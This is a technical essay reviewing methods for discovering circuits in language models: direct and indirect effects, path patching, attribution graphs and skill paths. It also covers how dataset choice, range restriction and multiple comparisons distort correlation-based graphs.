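These results are good evidence that a pattern can be informative without being a cause, but they concern correlations across hundreds of separately trained models, whereas a graph of one model's components uses correlations across inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads that work against the rule may be side effects of learning it, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are side effects, training is the common cause of both the heads and the behaviour. A researcher who only wants to predict which rule a new model will follow can still use the correlation, but adding such a head to a circuit for the nesting rule would include a component that makes the model worse at following that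 rule.

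## How examining only direct edges misses indirect causal paths

Correlation can put a direct edge between two components that are connected only through others. Conversely, a method that examines edges one at a time loses one component's indirect effect on another, even a large one, if it drops any edge in the chain between them.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

In a linear graph, each component is a weighted sum of earlier components plus noise. The weight on the edge from A to C is A's direct effect on C, or how much C changes when A rises by one unit and every other component stays fixed. The total effect is how much C changes when A rises by one unit and the network recomputes every component after A. It equals the sum, over all paths from A to C, of the product of each path's edge weights. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

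Suppose the edge from A to B has a weight of 0.8, the edge from B to C has 0.5, and the edge from A to C has 0.1. The direct effect of A on C is 0.1, the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total effect is 0.5. If a matrix W holds all the edge weights, the total effects are

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

As in network deconvolution, the higher powers add the longer paths. Here the series is finite because a single pass through the network has no loops.

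There are too many paths between attention heads to check one by one. In GPT-2 small, a path from a head in the first layer to a head in the last can skip each of the ten layers in between or pass through one of its 12 heads. That gives 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, paths between those two heads, compared with 9,504 direct edges among all 144 heads in the model.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components are in the graph. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the IOI circuit and called a route between two heads direct if it passed through no other head, even if it passed through MLPs. Adding the MLPs to the graph would make some of those direct effects indirect.

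Transformers aren't linear, so the size of each effect also depends on the prompt, and the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total. The terminology can also be confusing. Mueller explains that researchers who patch a component and measure the change in the output often call the result an "indirect effect", because the prompt affects the output through that component. The same change is the component's total effect on the output, because the network recomputes all the later layers.

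### Scoring only effects on the output

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes circuit discovery as a process that keeps an edge if intervening on it worsens a target score. This score is usually computed from the model's output, so a search based on direct effects finds only the last step of the computation.

The IOI circuit is an example. In the prompt about Elon and Sam, the network has to avoid the repeated name, Elon. Wang's team replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the final scores. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, mainly the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from 0) and two negative name movers. This shows which heads write the answer but not how they pick the right name.

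The team then patched each head only along its path to the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. This identified four more heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first mention of the repeated name and less to the correct name. They called the four "S-inhibition heads", where S is the subject, the repeated name. These heads act mainly by changing where other heads attend, so their direct effect on the output is a poor measure of their importance.

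The team repeated the procedure to trace the circuit further back. They found that previous-token heads affect induction heads, which affect the S-inhibition heads, which affect the name movers. A previous-token head's influence therefore passes through three other types of head before it reaches the output. Ordinary activation patching measures total effects, so it could detect that influence but wouldn't show the route. Correlating each head with the right answer wouldn't show the route either.

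Even a search based on total effects can miss what activates a component. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing a numbered list, but an important succession feature in layer 3 had no incoming edges. Mueller reran the method using that feature's activity as the score instead of the output. The new graph contained a chain from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, to features for increasing sequences in layer 2.

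This was a single feature, and Mueller labelled the graph by hand. The graph also included features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data, which shows a drawback of the approach. If researchers keep everything that affects some intermediate component, the graph soon becomes unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links and using more varied data to filter out the accidental ones.

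A well-chosen intermediate target can also make the graph smaller. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traced a language model's refusals in two stages, first from the prompt to an internal state and then from that state to the output. The two graphs had 10,699 edges in total, about half as many as a direct search from input to output needed for comparable faithfulness. However, a researcher has to know which intermediate state to look for.

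### Edges that skip layers

Some correlation-based methods, including Deng's, link features only in adjacent layers. A graph restricted in this way would leave out most of the connections in the circuits that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* analysed. Edges that skip at least one layer made up 62.2% of the total in Pythia-70m and 88.7% in Pythia-410m. Long edges are not overrepresented, because these shares are about what one would expect from the number of layers. Pythia-70m has six layers, and 10 of its 15 pairs of layers (67%) are not adjacent. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, 92% of pairs are not adjacent.

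If the features in an adjacent-layer graph describe the residual stream itself, what one layer writes should stay in the stream, and a long edge should appear as a chain of copies, like the "panic" features that Balcells and colleagues found in successive layers. This requires the autoencoder in every layer to find its own copy. If one copy is missing, the researcher can't trace the path back any further, a problem that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call "chain-breaking" in *Circuit Tracing*.

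Limiting the number of steps in a traced path causes a similar problem. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) describes a method that records one pass through GPT-2 small and follows strong attention weights from token to token. Extracting a circuit this way and checking it by ablation takes about a dozen passes, compared with 145 for intervening on every head. On a test of repeated text, the method nearly always found three well-known heads in layers 4 and 5, but found those in later layers only sometimes. The failures the paper lists include missing paths longer than the fixed step limit and following strong attention that doesn't affect the answer.

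### Weak edges and cancelling paths

A threshold can remove every edge on every path between two strongly related components. Suppose A feeds ten intermediates, each with a correlation of 0.30 with A and separate noise, and C is the sum of the ten. If every component except C has a variance of 1, then

var(C) = 10 + 90 × 0.30² = 18.1

r(A, C) = 10 × 0.30 / √18.1 = 0.71

r(intermediate, C) = (1 + 9 × 0.30²) / √18.1 = 0.43

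The noise in the ten intermediates partly averages out in the sum, while A's contributions add up. A threshold of 0.5 deletes all 20 edges, even though A accounts for half of the variance in C. If the method compares components in distant layers, it will draw a direct edge from A to C, which correctly links the two but leaves out the intermediates. If it compares only adjacent layers, it will leave A and C unconnected.

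Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem in general. With 100 intermediates that each have a correlation of 0.10 with A, the correlation between A and C is still 0.71, but each intermediate has a correlation of only 0.14 with C. A threshold low enough to keep those edges would also keep many accidental ones.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives some evidence that pruning harms longer computations more. It uses circuits to decide which parts of GPT-2 Large to change when updating a fact. When the circuits had only 100 to 300 edges, the edited model correctly answered about 62% of questions that needed one fact, but only about 25% of those that needed a chain of four. Performance levelled off above 2,000 edges. The paper's explanation is that chains of reasoning need more connections. But four-step questions are harder anyway, and these results measure how well the edits worked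 rather than which paths the original model used.

Paths can also cancel each other out. Let

B = A + noise

C = 0.5 A − 0.5 B + noise

The direct path from A to C contributes 0.5 and the path through B contributes 1 × (−0.5), so the total effect is zero. The correlation between A and C is also zero, although all three edges are real. Changing A and letting the network recompute B would not change C on average. Changing A while holding B fixed would reveal the direct effect of 0.5. Partial correlation also works in this linear example. If A and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the partial correlation of A and C given B is 0.33.

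Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, treat sets of paths that approximately cancel as unimportant, but they warn that cancellation often depends on the data. A's effects on C, for example, would stop cancelling if B had an upper limit and some other input pushed it there. B could no longer rise with A, so A would have an effect of 0.5 on C. Partial cancellation is plausible in real circuits. GPT-2 small's name movers and negative name movers attend to the same names but push the output in opposite directions, so an earlier head that redirected both would have effects that partly offset each other.

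### Intermediates missing from the graph

If A affects C only through B, and B isn't in the graph, no analysis of the remaining edges can recover the true path. B may be part of an SAE's reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues include these errors in their graphs as nodes, but the error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path traced back to one stops there. In one example, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

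An intermediate can also be missing from a graph because it was inactive. Ameisen's team found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but a graph of active features leaves out that step.

Correlation is especially poor at detecting this kind of suppression. If two features are each active on 1% of tokens and never on the same token, their Pearson correlation is only −0.01. One feature might always switch the other off, yet their correlation would be almost the same as that of two unrelated features. Their co-occurrence count would be zero, so a method that keeps only pairs with high counts would discard them.

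Whole attention heads can also be too coarse a unit for finding indirect paths. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained five-layer transformers on a task that required them to follow two links in a sequence. In one model, a search over directions, which are smaller units than whole heads, kept seven. Four formed the expected circuit, and the other three raised accuracy further, apparently by using additional paths through the residual stream. According to the paper, existing methods that treat each head as one component would miss this structure.

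### Why edges can't simply be chained

Even a graph with all the right edges doesn't show which paths matter. A may not affect C even if A affects B and B affects C. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks because of it, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

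The same can happen with a threshold. Suppose A contributes 1 to B, other components contribute 2, and C is on whenever B is above 1. Ablating A lowers B from 3 to 2, and ablating B switches C off, so both edges pass an ablation test. But ablating A leaves C on, because B is still above 1.

Mueller concludes that researchers should treat each edge as a purely local relationship unless the intermediate component is a bottleneck that all of the upstream component's influence must pass through. The residual stream as a whole could be such a bottleneck, but single neurons, heads and features usually aren't. The argument is convincing as a warning but goes too far as a default. It relies partly on the fact that neural networks are unlikely to meet certain conditions that guarantee dependence along a chain. A chain can still carry an effect without that guarantee, and in a linear graph the effects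 along different paths cancel exactly only for special combinations of weights. For continuous effects, Mueller makes the more modest claim that the effect from one end of a chain to the other may be very small even if every link is strong. Researchers therefore have to measure effects along whole paths.

Redundancy makes those measurements harder. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight backup heads to the circuit. Mueller classifies this as preemption, where one cause prevents another from acting. Patching one head at a time in the intact network would not have revealed the backups' role.

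Even the final circuit was incomplete. Wang's team looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but a search that chose heads one by one to maximise the difference found one of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full network must therefore have routes that the circuit's 26 heads don't include.

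Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown a large language model to have several causes that are active at once and each sufficient alone. Usually, the effects of several causes add up, so each cause can be detected. This was true of the three extra units in the five-layer transformer, each of which helped a little. Testing combinations would show whether a model has such individually sufficient causes, but *Query Circuits* (2025), which scores edges one at a time, notes that fully accounting for interactions between edges is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Mueller suggests an approach that needs less computation, which is to activate components that are off as well as ablating those that are on. If either of two components can switch on C, turning on one while both are off will reveal its effect.

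### Path patching

Wang's team used path patching one step at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to test any set of complete paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose results are added to a residual stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. The researcher gives the paths that supposedly matter the original prompt and gives all the others a different prompt. If the chosen paths really are enough, the output should stay the same. The share they explain is

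1 − (average change when the other paths get a different prompt) / (average change when all paths do)

They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head marks each token with the one before it. A later induction head finds a token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. The researchers tested this explanation on ordinary web text in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and counted only the paths through its two induction heads.

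| Paths included | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Plus routes through other first-layer heads at the same token | 48.6% |
| Plus routes from up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Plus routes for repeating earlier words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The induction heads read the current token, and the token they copy, directly from the residual stream, but they also received information about those tokens indirectly, through other heads in the first layer. The standard explanation assumes only the direct path. One of the induction heads also seemed to raise the chance of any earlier word reappearing, even where the surrounding words didn't match.

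These results are strong evidence that an explanation based on a few direct connections can leave out most of a component's behaviour. They also show how laborious path patching is. The researchers had to think of each new set of paths themselves, partly by looking at where heads attended and which words the current explanation got wrong, and over a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

A high score wouldn't prove that the list of paths was complete either. If five identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any three of them fully explain it, so a circuit could omit the other two and still score highly. Path patching can follow influence on attention, as it did for the S-inhibition heads, but only along the routes a researcher chooses to test. It also shows where a computation happens but not what each part computes.

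### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues automated more of the search. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features can replace the MLP. In the cross-layer version they used, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they froze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each layer's input. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and reconstruction errors, and each contribution becomes an edge in an attribution graph.

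To find indirect influence, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then apply the formula for total effects in a linear graph. For example, suppose a feature gets 20% of its input directly from an early feature and 80% from an intermediate one, and the intermediate feature gets half of its input from the early one. The early feature's influence is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, while a direct-edge analysis would give only 0.2. The researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten. A weak edge can survive this pruning if it belongs to an important path.

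Absolute values prevent opposing paths from cancelling, but they also mean that influence doesn't estimate the total effect. In the earlier example with C = 0.5 A − 0.5 B, ignoring the noise, A would have the maximum influence of 1 on C, although its total effect is zero.

The team checked the influence scores by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. Influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did, and direct edges did better than activity alone. For effects on later features, influence and ablation had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This is good evidence that following paths adds information, but part of the agreement results from the experiment's design, because the researchers kept attention patterns fixed during the ablations too. They acknowledge that this makes an experiment almost bound to confirm direct effects between features. Longer paths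 are a harder test. When the researchers compared disturbances in the transcoder version with the same disturbances in the original model, the two were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers.

Errors also cut off many paths. In one example with cross-layer transcoders, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, it was 37%. In both cases, the rest began at error nodes.

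Freezing attention causes a more serious problem, because the graph can't explain why a head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the interesting part, which is the match between the two mentions of "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter of the right option but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly through attention, so this method would miss their most important effect.

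Cross-layer features can also hide real intermediate steps. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out the later layers where, with separate transcoders, the Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced one another. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph shows an indirect effect as a direct one.

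In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) directly compared attribution graphs with co-activation. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that often makes stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. In each test, they suppressed the same feature for red and three others, varying only how they chose those three. They generated 240 images with each method, and a person labelled the images without knowing which method was used for each.

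| How they chose the three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Feature for red only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Co-activation with the feature for red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two methods was not statistically significant. Attribution destroyed fewer objects, about 33 in total. These included all 30 images of a blue strawberry, so it destroyed almost none on the other seven prompts. Attribution had a larger advantage in the two related image generators that Mazur and colleagues tested. When FLUX.1[dev] originally produced the wrong colour, attribution corrected it in 81.9% of cases and co-activation in 62.7%.

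Co-activation was therefore good at finding features that affect the colour, but it was less selective than attribution. Features can be active together with red because they help represent the object, and suppressing them damages the object. The comparison slightly favours attribution, because the researchers had already used three of the eight prompts to demonstrate their chosen features. It also tests only which features to suppress, not whether individual edges are correct.

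### Skill paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, treat a whole path as the unit of analysis. The main obstacle is that an MLP receives the sum of several inputs and responds nonlinearly, so its response to one input depends on the others. They separate the inputs by adding a compensation term:

MLP(attention + X) = MLP(attention) + MLP(X) + compensation

where X is the layer's input. For instance, if the MLP were just a ReLU, with inputs of 3 from X and −1 from attention, the true output would be 2. The separate outputs are 3 and 0, so the compensation term is −1. With these terms, the pieces add up exactly to the original layer. Each layer of GPT-2 small becomes 29 pieces, including one for each head and one for each head followed by the MLP.

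The researchers then use ACDC to find circuits for small batches of prompts that require a skill such as induction. They repeat this with altered prompts that remove the skill but keep the background text, and with prompts reduced to the last token. A skill path is one that appears often in the original circuits but not in the other two kinds. This comparison should remove paths that respond to the topic or to common word pairs. A single circuit for the whole dataset could include such paths.

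When Chen and colleagues removed the skill paths, the circuits almost never produced the original answer, while removing 500 random paths did much less damage. This supports the claim that the skill paths matter, but the comparison favors that claim because random paths may be unimportant for many reasons. The score counts how often a path appears in circuits and doesn't measure the size of its effect.

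Skill paths exclude everything except the skill by design, so they can't reproduce the network's full output, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also exclude the compensation terms, which contain the interactions between inputs, and they don't explain how attention patterns form. An edge into a head doesn't show whether it changes where the head attends or what it copies, which was the key distinction for the S-inhibition heads.

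Chen and colleagues argue that path patching still intervenes on only one component or edge at a time and so can't avoid the problems Mueller described. This criticism is fair to Wang's step-by-step version but less so to Goldowsky-Dill's, which can give a single complete path its own input. Neither version solves preemption, since a backup path may become active only after the researcher disables the main one.

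### An attempt to read whole circuits in GPT-2 small

In a LessWrong post, David Udell describes a project that tried to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small by connecting features from single-layer SAEs. The team reimplemented Marks and colleagues' gradient-based method. To estimate a direct edge from A to C, they had to subtract any effect that passed through an intermediate B, since they would otherwise count that path twice in the gradient.

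They examined five prompts, including "Make America Great" and "The biggest name in basketball is Michael". For each one, they took the feature just before the output with the largest estimated effect and checked which words it promoted. Only two of the five features matched the model's top prediction: one for closing brackets after "Copyright (C" and one for "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Tracing back from those two didn't help, because for each, two of the three strongest earlier features had no clear meaning and the third responded to casual exclamations. Two of the three were also the same for both prompts, although the prompts have little in common.

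Udell concludes that approximations of single layers can't be combined into full explanations and that something like Anthropic's cross-layer features is probably necessary. Five prompts are too few to establish this. The test also depended on whether a person could interpret the features, and a feature with no obvious meaning can still have a causal effect. Ablating individual features with clear meanings did have sensible effects on the output, so the features weren't useless. The comparison with Anthropic's results doesn't isolate the benefit of cross-layer features, because Anthropic also used different models and grouped related features by hand.

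## How the choice of dataset changes the correlations

Even a graph that contained every component and every path would depend on the inputs used to build it. The correlation between two components depends on the network's weights, which determine how one responds to the other, and on the dataset, which determines how much each component varies and what else varies with it. The same weights can therefore produce a strong edge on one dataset and no edge on another, much as XOR's correlation with its inputs depends on how often those inputs are on.

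### Components that vary too little

Suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The covariance of x and y is 1 and the variance of y is 2, so r = 1/√2, or 0.71. If the standard deviation of x is halved, perhaps by using prompts about one topic instead of many, the variance of x falls to 0.25 and that of y to 1.25, so r falls to 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45. A graph with a threshold of 0.5 would lose the edge, although a one-unit rise in x still raises y by one unit. Doubling the original standard deviation would raise r to 0.89.

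Statisticians call this problem range restriction. The regression slope is 1 in all three cases, so when the relationship is linear, the slope is a better indicator than r of whether the mechanism has changed.

If a component's activity is the same on every input, its correlation with any other component is undefined (0/0), and the pair gets no score. Prompt templates make this common because they keep most of the wording fixed. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Components that distinguish the two leaders will differ between the prompts, but components that register that the answer should be a country will not, even if the model couldn't answer without them. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about patching, which also misses these components because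 replacing a component's activity with identical activity changes nothing. Setting the activity to zero could still reveal them.

### Properties that always occur together

In prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which Marks and colleagues used to study verb agreement, the subject is also the last noun before the verb. A component that tracks the subject and one that tracks the last noun could have identical recorded activations. Every measure of association would then give them the same score, even if only one affected the verb.

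Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a different pair, "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". These prompts separate the subject from the last noun, but "table" is singular in both, so a component that tracks the last noun has no variance. To vary the singular or plural form of each noun independently, a researcher would also need "The book on the tables" and "The books on the tables".

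### Mixing types of input

Combining different types of prompt can reverse a correlation. Suppose components A and B have these values on three questions and three statements:

| Prompt type | A | B | r within type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
| Statements | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

Over all six prompts, the correlation between A and B is r = −0.54. Their covariance is the average covariance within the prompt types (0.67) plus the covariance of the types' averages (−2.25). The second term is negative because A averages higher on statements and B averages higher on questions. If the types' averages were closer together, the two terms could cancel, and the correlation would be zero.

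Mixing types of text can also create a correlation. Suppose two components are uncorrelated within code and within prose, but both are on average two standard deviations more active in code. Their correlation is 0.50 in a dataset that is half code and 0.16 in one that is 5% code, even though the network and its behaviour on each type of text are the same.

The correlation graphs of real language models change with the text. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) computed a separate table of Pearson correlations for each of about 10,000 web texts, treating every entry in a layer's vector as a neuron. They trained simple models to predict from each table how well the language model had predicted the text. On new texts, the tables explained 85 to 91% of the variance in prediction performance for three small language models, so the differences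 between tables can't be only sampling noise. The neurons' activity itself explained only 39 to 43%.

But Zheng and colleagues also found that, in two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the 50 neurons with the strongest overall connections were among the most connected in every text. Setting the most connected 1% of neurons in a middle layer to zero cut accuracy on the MMLU exam by 45 to 70%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. These results are good evidence that correlations can identify important neurons across many web texts, but weaker evidence about circuits, because a neuron can remain highly connected while the neurons it is connected to change.

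### Rare features and billions of comparisons

If two features are each active on eight tokens and share four of them, their Jaccard similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. One more shared token would raise it to 0.45, and one fewer would lower it to 0.23. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 4 is uncertain by about 50% and a count of 100 by about 10%.

Researchers often exclude the rarest cases because correlations based on few activations are less reliable. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint activations may be spurious. In one analysis, *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of features that respond to slang, drops any feature that is active fewer than ten times or on less than 5% of slang tokens. However, this kind of filter can discard features for very specific concepts.

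Scoring many pairs also produces false edges by chance. Balcells and colleagues scored about six billion pairs. If none of them were related, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 6,000 edges. In a small dataset, these false edges can have sizeable correlations. With 100 independent prompts and normally distributed activity, one unrelated pair in a million has a correlation stronger than about 0.46 in either direction. With ten million independent tokens, the same cut-off falls to about 0.0015, so almost any real association passes the test, however weak. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, which makes chance correlations larger than these figures.

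The usual correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. Limiting the chance of any false edge among six billion pairs to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 8 in a trillion for each test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what can happen without such a correction. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The paper repeats the mistake using BERT, a language model, with random weights. It correlates patterns of activity on 300 film-review sentences with whether each review is positive. Many of the correlations appear statistically significant, but they are weak enough that a correction should remove them.

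A correction for chance doesn't remove every false discovery, because an untrained network still responds to its input. Two components with random weights may both be active on the same word, and their correlation will be real and repeatable. The paper therefore recommends running the analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well. For a correlation graph, this is a stricter test than shuffling the recordings, because shuffling also destroys any correlation that comes from the text.

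### What a larger sample repairs

More data from the same source reduces sampling error, which comes from the particular examples the researcher happened to draw. For roughly normal data, the standard error of a correlation r is about (1 − r²)/√n, where n is the number of independent examples. A correlation of 0.5 therefore has a standard error of 0.075 with 100 examples and 0.0075 with 10,000. Balcells and colleagues' scores differed by 0.0002 on average between 10 million and 100 million tokens, though most of them were close to zero anyway. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in image-processing transformers became steadily more consistent as the number of images grew.

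More data of the same kind doesn't widen the range of input types in the dataset. A million prompts like "The teacher" and "The teachers" would give very precise correlations but still not separate the subject from the last noun, because they are the same word in every prompt.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) is the most detailed study of sampling error in circuit discovery. They ran the gradient-based method EAP-ig on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate fresh samples, they used the bootstrap, which draws examples from the original dataset with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Each new dataset repeats some examples and omits about 37% of them. They made 100 such datasets for each case and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their edges. They also tried paraphrased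 prompts and new data from the same generator.

The paraphrasing test covered five combinations of model and task because it left out subject-verb agreement. The last two columns compare the methods on those five combinations. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the dataset | Jaccard, all cases | Jaccard, same five cases | Circuit error, same five cases |
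|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New data from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.56 share 72% of their edges, which is more overlap than a reader might expect from the score. But Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under the bootstrap, and only one of their eight cases reached it. In that case, GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, every resample gave the same circuit.

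They conclude that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, even though individual edges vary with the sample. The comparison doesn't support this very well. A bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so the first two rows should be similar. The large gap between them suggests that the tests differed in some other way, perhaps in dataset size.

Méloux and colleagues have stronger evidence on the source of the instability. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of each edge by intervention, and its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 inputs would reduce the error to about 5% of the mean for the exact effects and about 10% for EAP's estimates. This is accurate enough to identify the strongest edges, but small errors can still move an edge across the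 cut-off. Correlation graphs also summarise a dataset and apply a cut-off, so they should have the same weakness, although the study tested only EAP and its variants.

### When the circuit itself differs between inputs

A better scoring method can reduce sampling error. EAP-ig applies one average slope to a component's whole change, while Wu and colleagues multiply the slope at each step by the component's change in that step. For four models, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits found with each set. Their method's circuits overlapped about as much as those from EAP-ig, and often more.

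The same improvement did not make circuits match across templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them. The overlap within groups makes it unlikely that the difference between groups is noise. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

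These results seem to conflict with the similarity of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. Averaging may partly explain the difference. If every dataset contains the same mixture of templates, the average scores will be similar each time, even if the resulting circuit combines several circuits and doesn't match what the network does on any single template.

The size of the components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used EAP-ig to select the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task, then built a task circuit from those selected in at least half of the examples. The task circuit typically covered 88.6% of an example's own circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Correlation methods often work with neurons or features, where the overlap between examples is apparently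 much lower. The high coverage for larger components is only partly reassuring, because many of them are selected for every task. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own.

Sometimes even complete data can't determine which circuit is right. In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR and tested every possible circuit inside it. Several circuits perfectly reproduced the network's answers on all four possible inputs, so there was no further data to collect. To choose between such circuits, a researcher would need another criterion, such as how each one responds to interventions on its internal components.

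### What fixed text leaves out

Circuit discovery usually uses a static dataset, meaning that the researcher chooses the text in advance and the network's behavior can't change it. If components A and B are active on exactly the same tokens throughout the dataset, the recordings can't show whether B would still be active if A were switched off. More text might help, but only if some natural text activates one component without the other.

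Activity can also differ when a model writes its own text. Suppose one component makes the model more likely to write "however", and another responds to that word. In fixed text, the word appears wherever the author put it. When the model writes, the first component can cause the word to appear and so activate the second at the next token. The two components may then be correlated across answers even if no path inside the model connects them. A model also tends to produce words it assigns high probability, so components that respond to surprising words may vary less than they do on human text.

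Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, built each model's graph from its own answers. They recorded the queries of every attention head on each token the model generated, averaged them over the answer, and linked heads whose averages varied together across questions. Models whose graphs combined tight clusters with short paths between them tended to do better on reasoning problems. However, Huang and colleagues didn't build the same graphs from fixed text, so their results don't show how much using the model's own answers changes the graph. Each model also produced different answers, so an early training checkpoint that writes repetitive text could have an unusual graph partly because of the text.

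### Remedies

Testing on held-out data removes nearly all chance edges. If 6,000 unrelated pairs pass a one-in-a-million test, the expected number that pass again on an independent sample is 0.006. But if the second sample uses the same templates, edges that come from confounded properties will pass both times.

Resampling shows which edges depend on a few examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that repeats the search many times, each time deleting random parts of the dataset, and keeps only the components that appear often enough. The result provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. In tests on 100 classes of images, circuits from 40 runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.97, but high agreement was likely because the runs used the same data and differed only in their random deletions. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a new type of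 input. Resampling can't reveal anything about two features that are never active together in the original recordings, because they won't be active together in any resample either.

Researchers can avoid reversals from pooling by stratifying the data, or calculating the correlations separately for each type of input. This leaves fewer examples per type. For instance, a pair with ten joint activations averages only two per type if there are five types. Stratifying also requires knowing which types matter, and Wu and colleagues note that there is still no principled way to tell in advance which templates will use the same circuit.

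Contrastive pairs, which differ in one chosen property, give more control. A researcher can correlate the differences within pairs, which cancels out the topic and other shared wording. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several variants of the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". One swaps the first two names, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Another changes the second "John" to "Mary", which changes the right answer but keeps the first two names in order. Comparing the two pairs can show whether a component tracks the position of a name or its role. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for exploring a circuit and a wider range of prompts for confirming it, because a pair can't show how a component responds to anything the pair holds constant.

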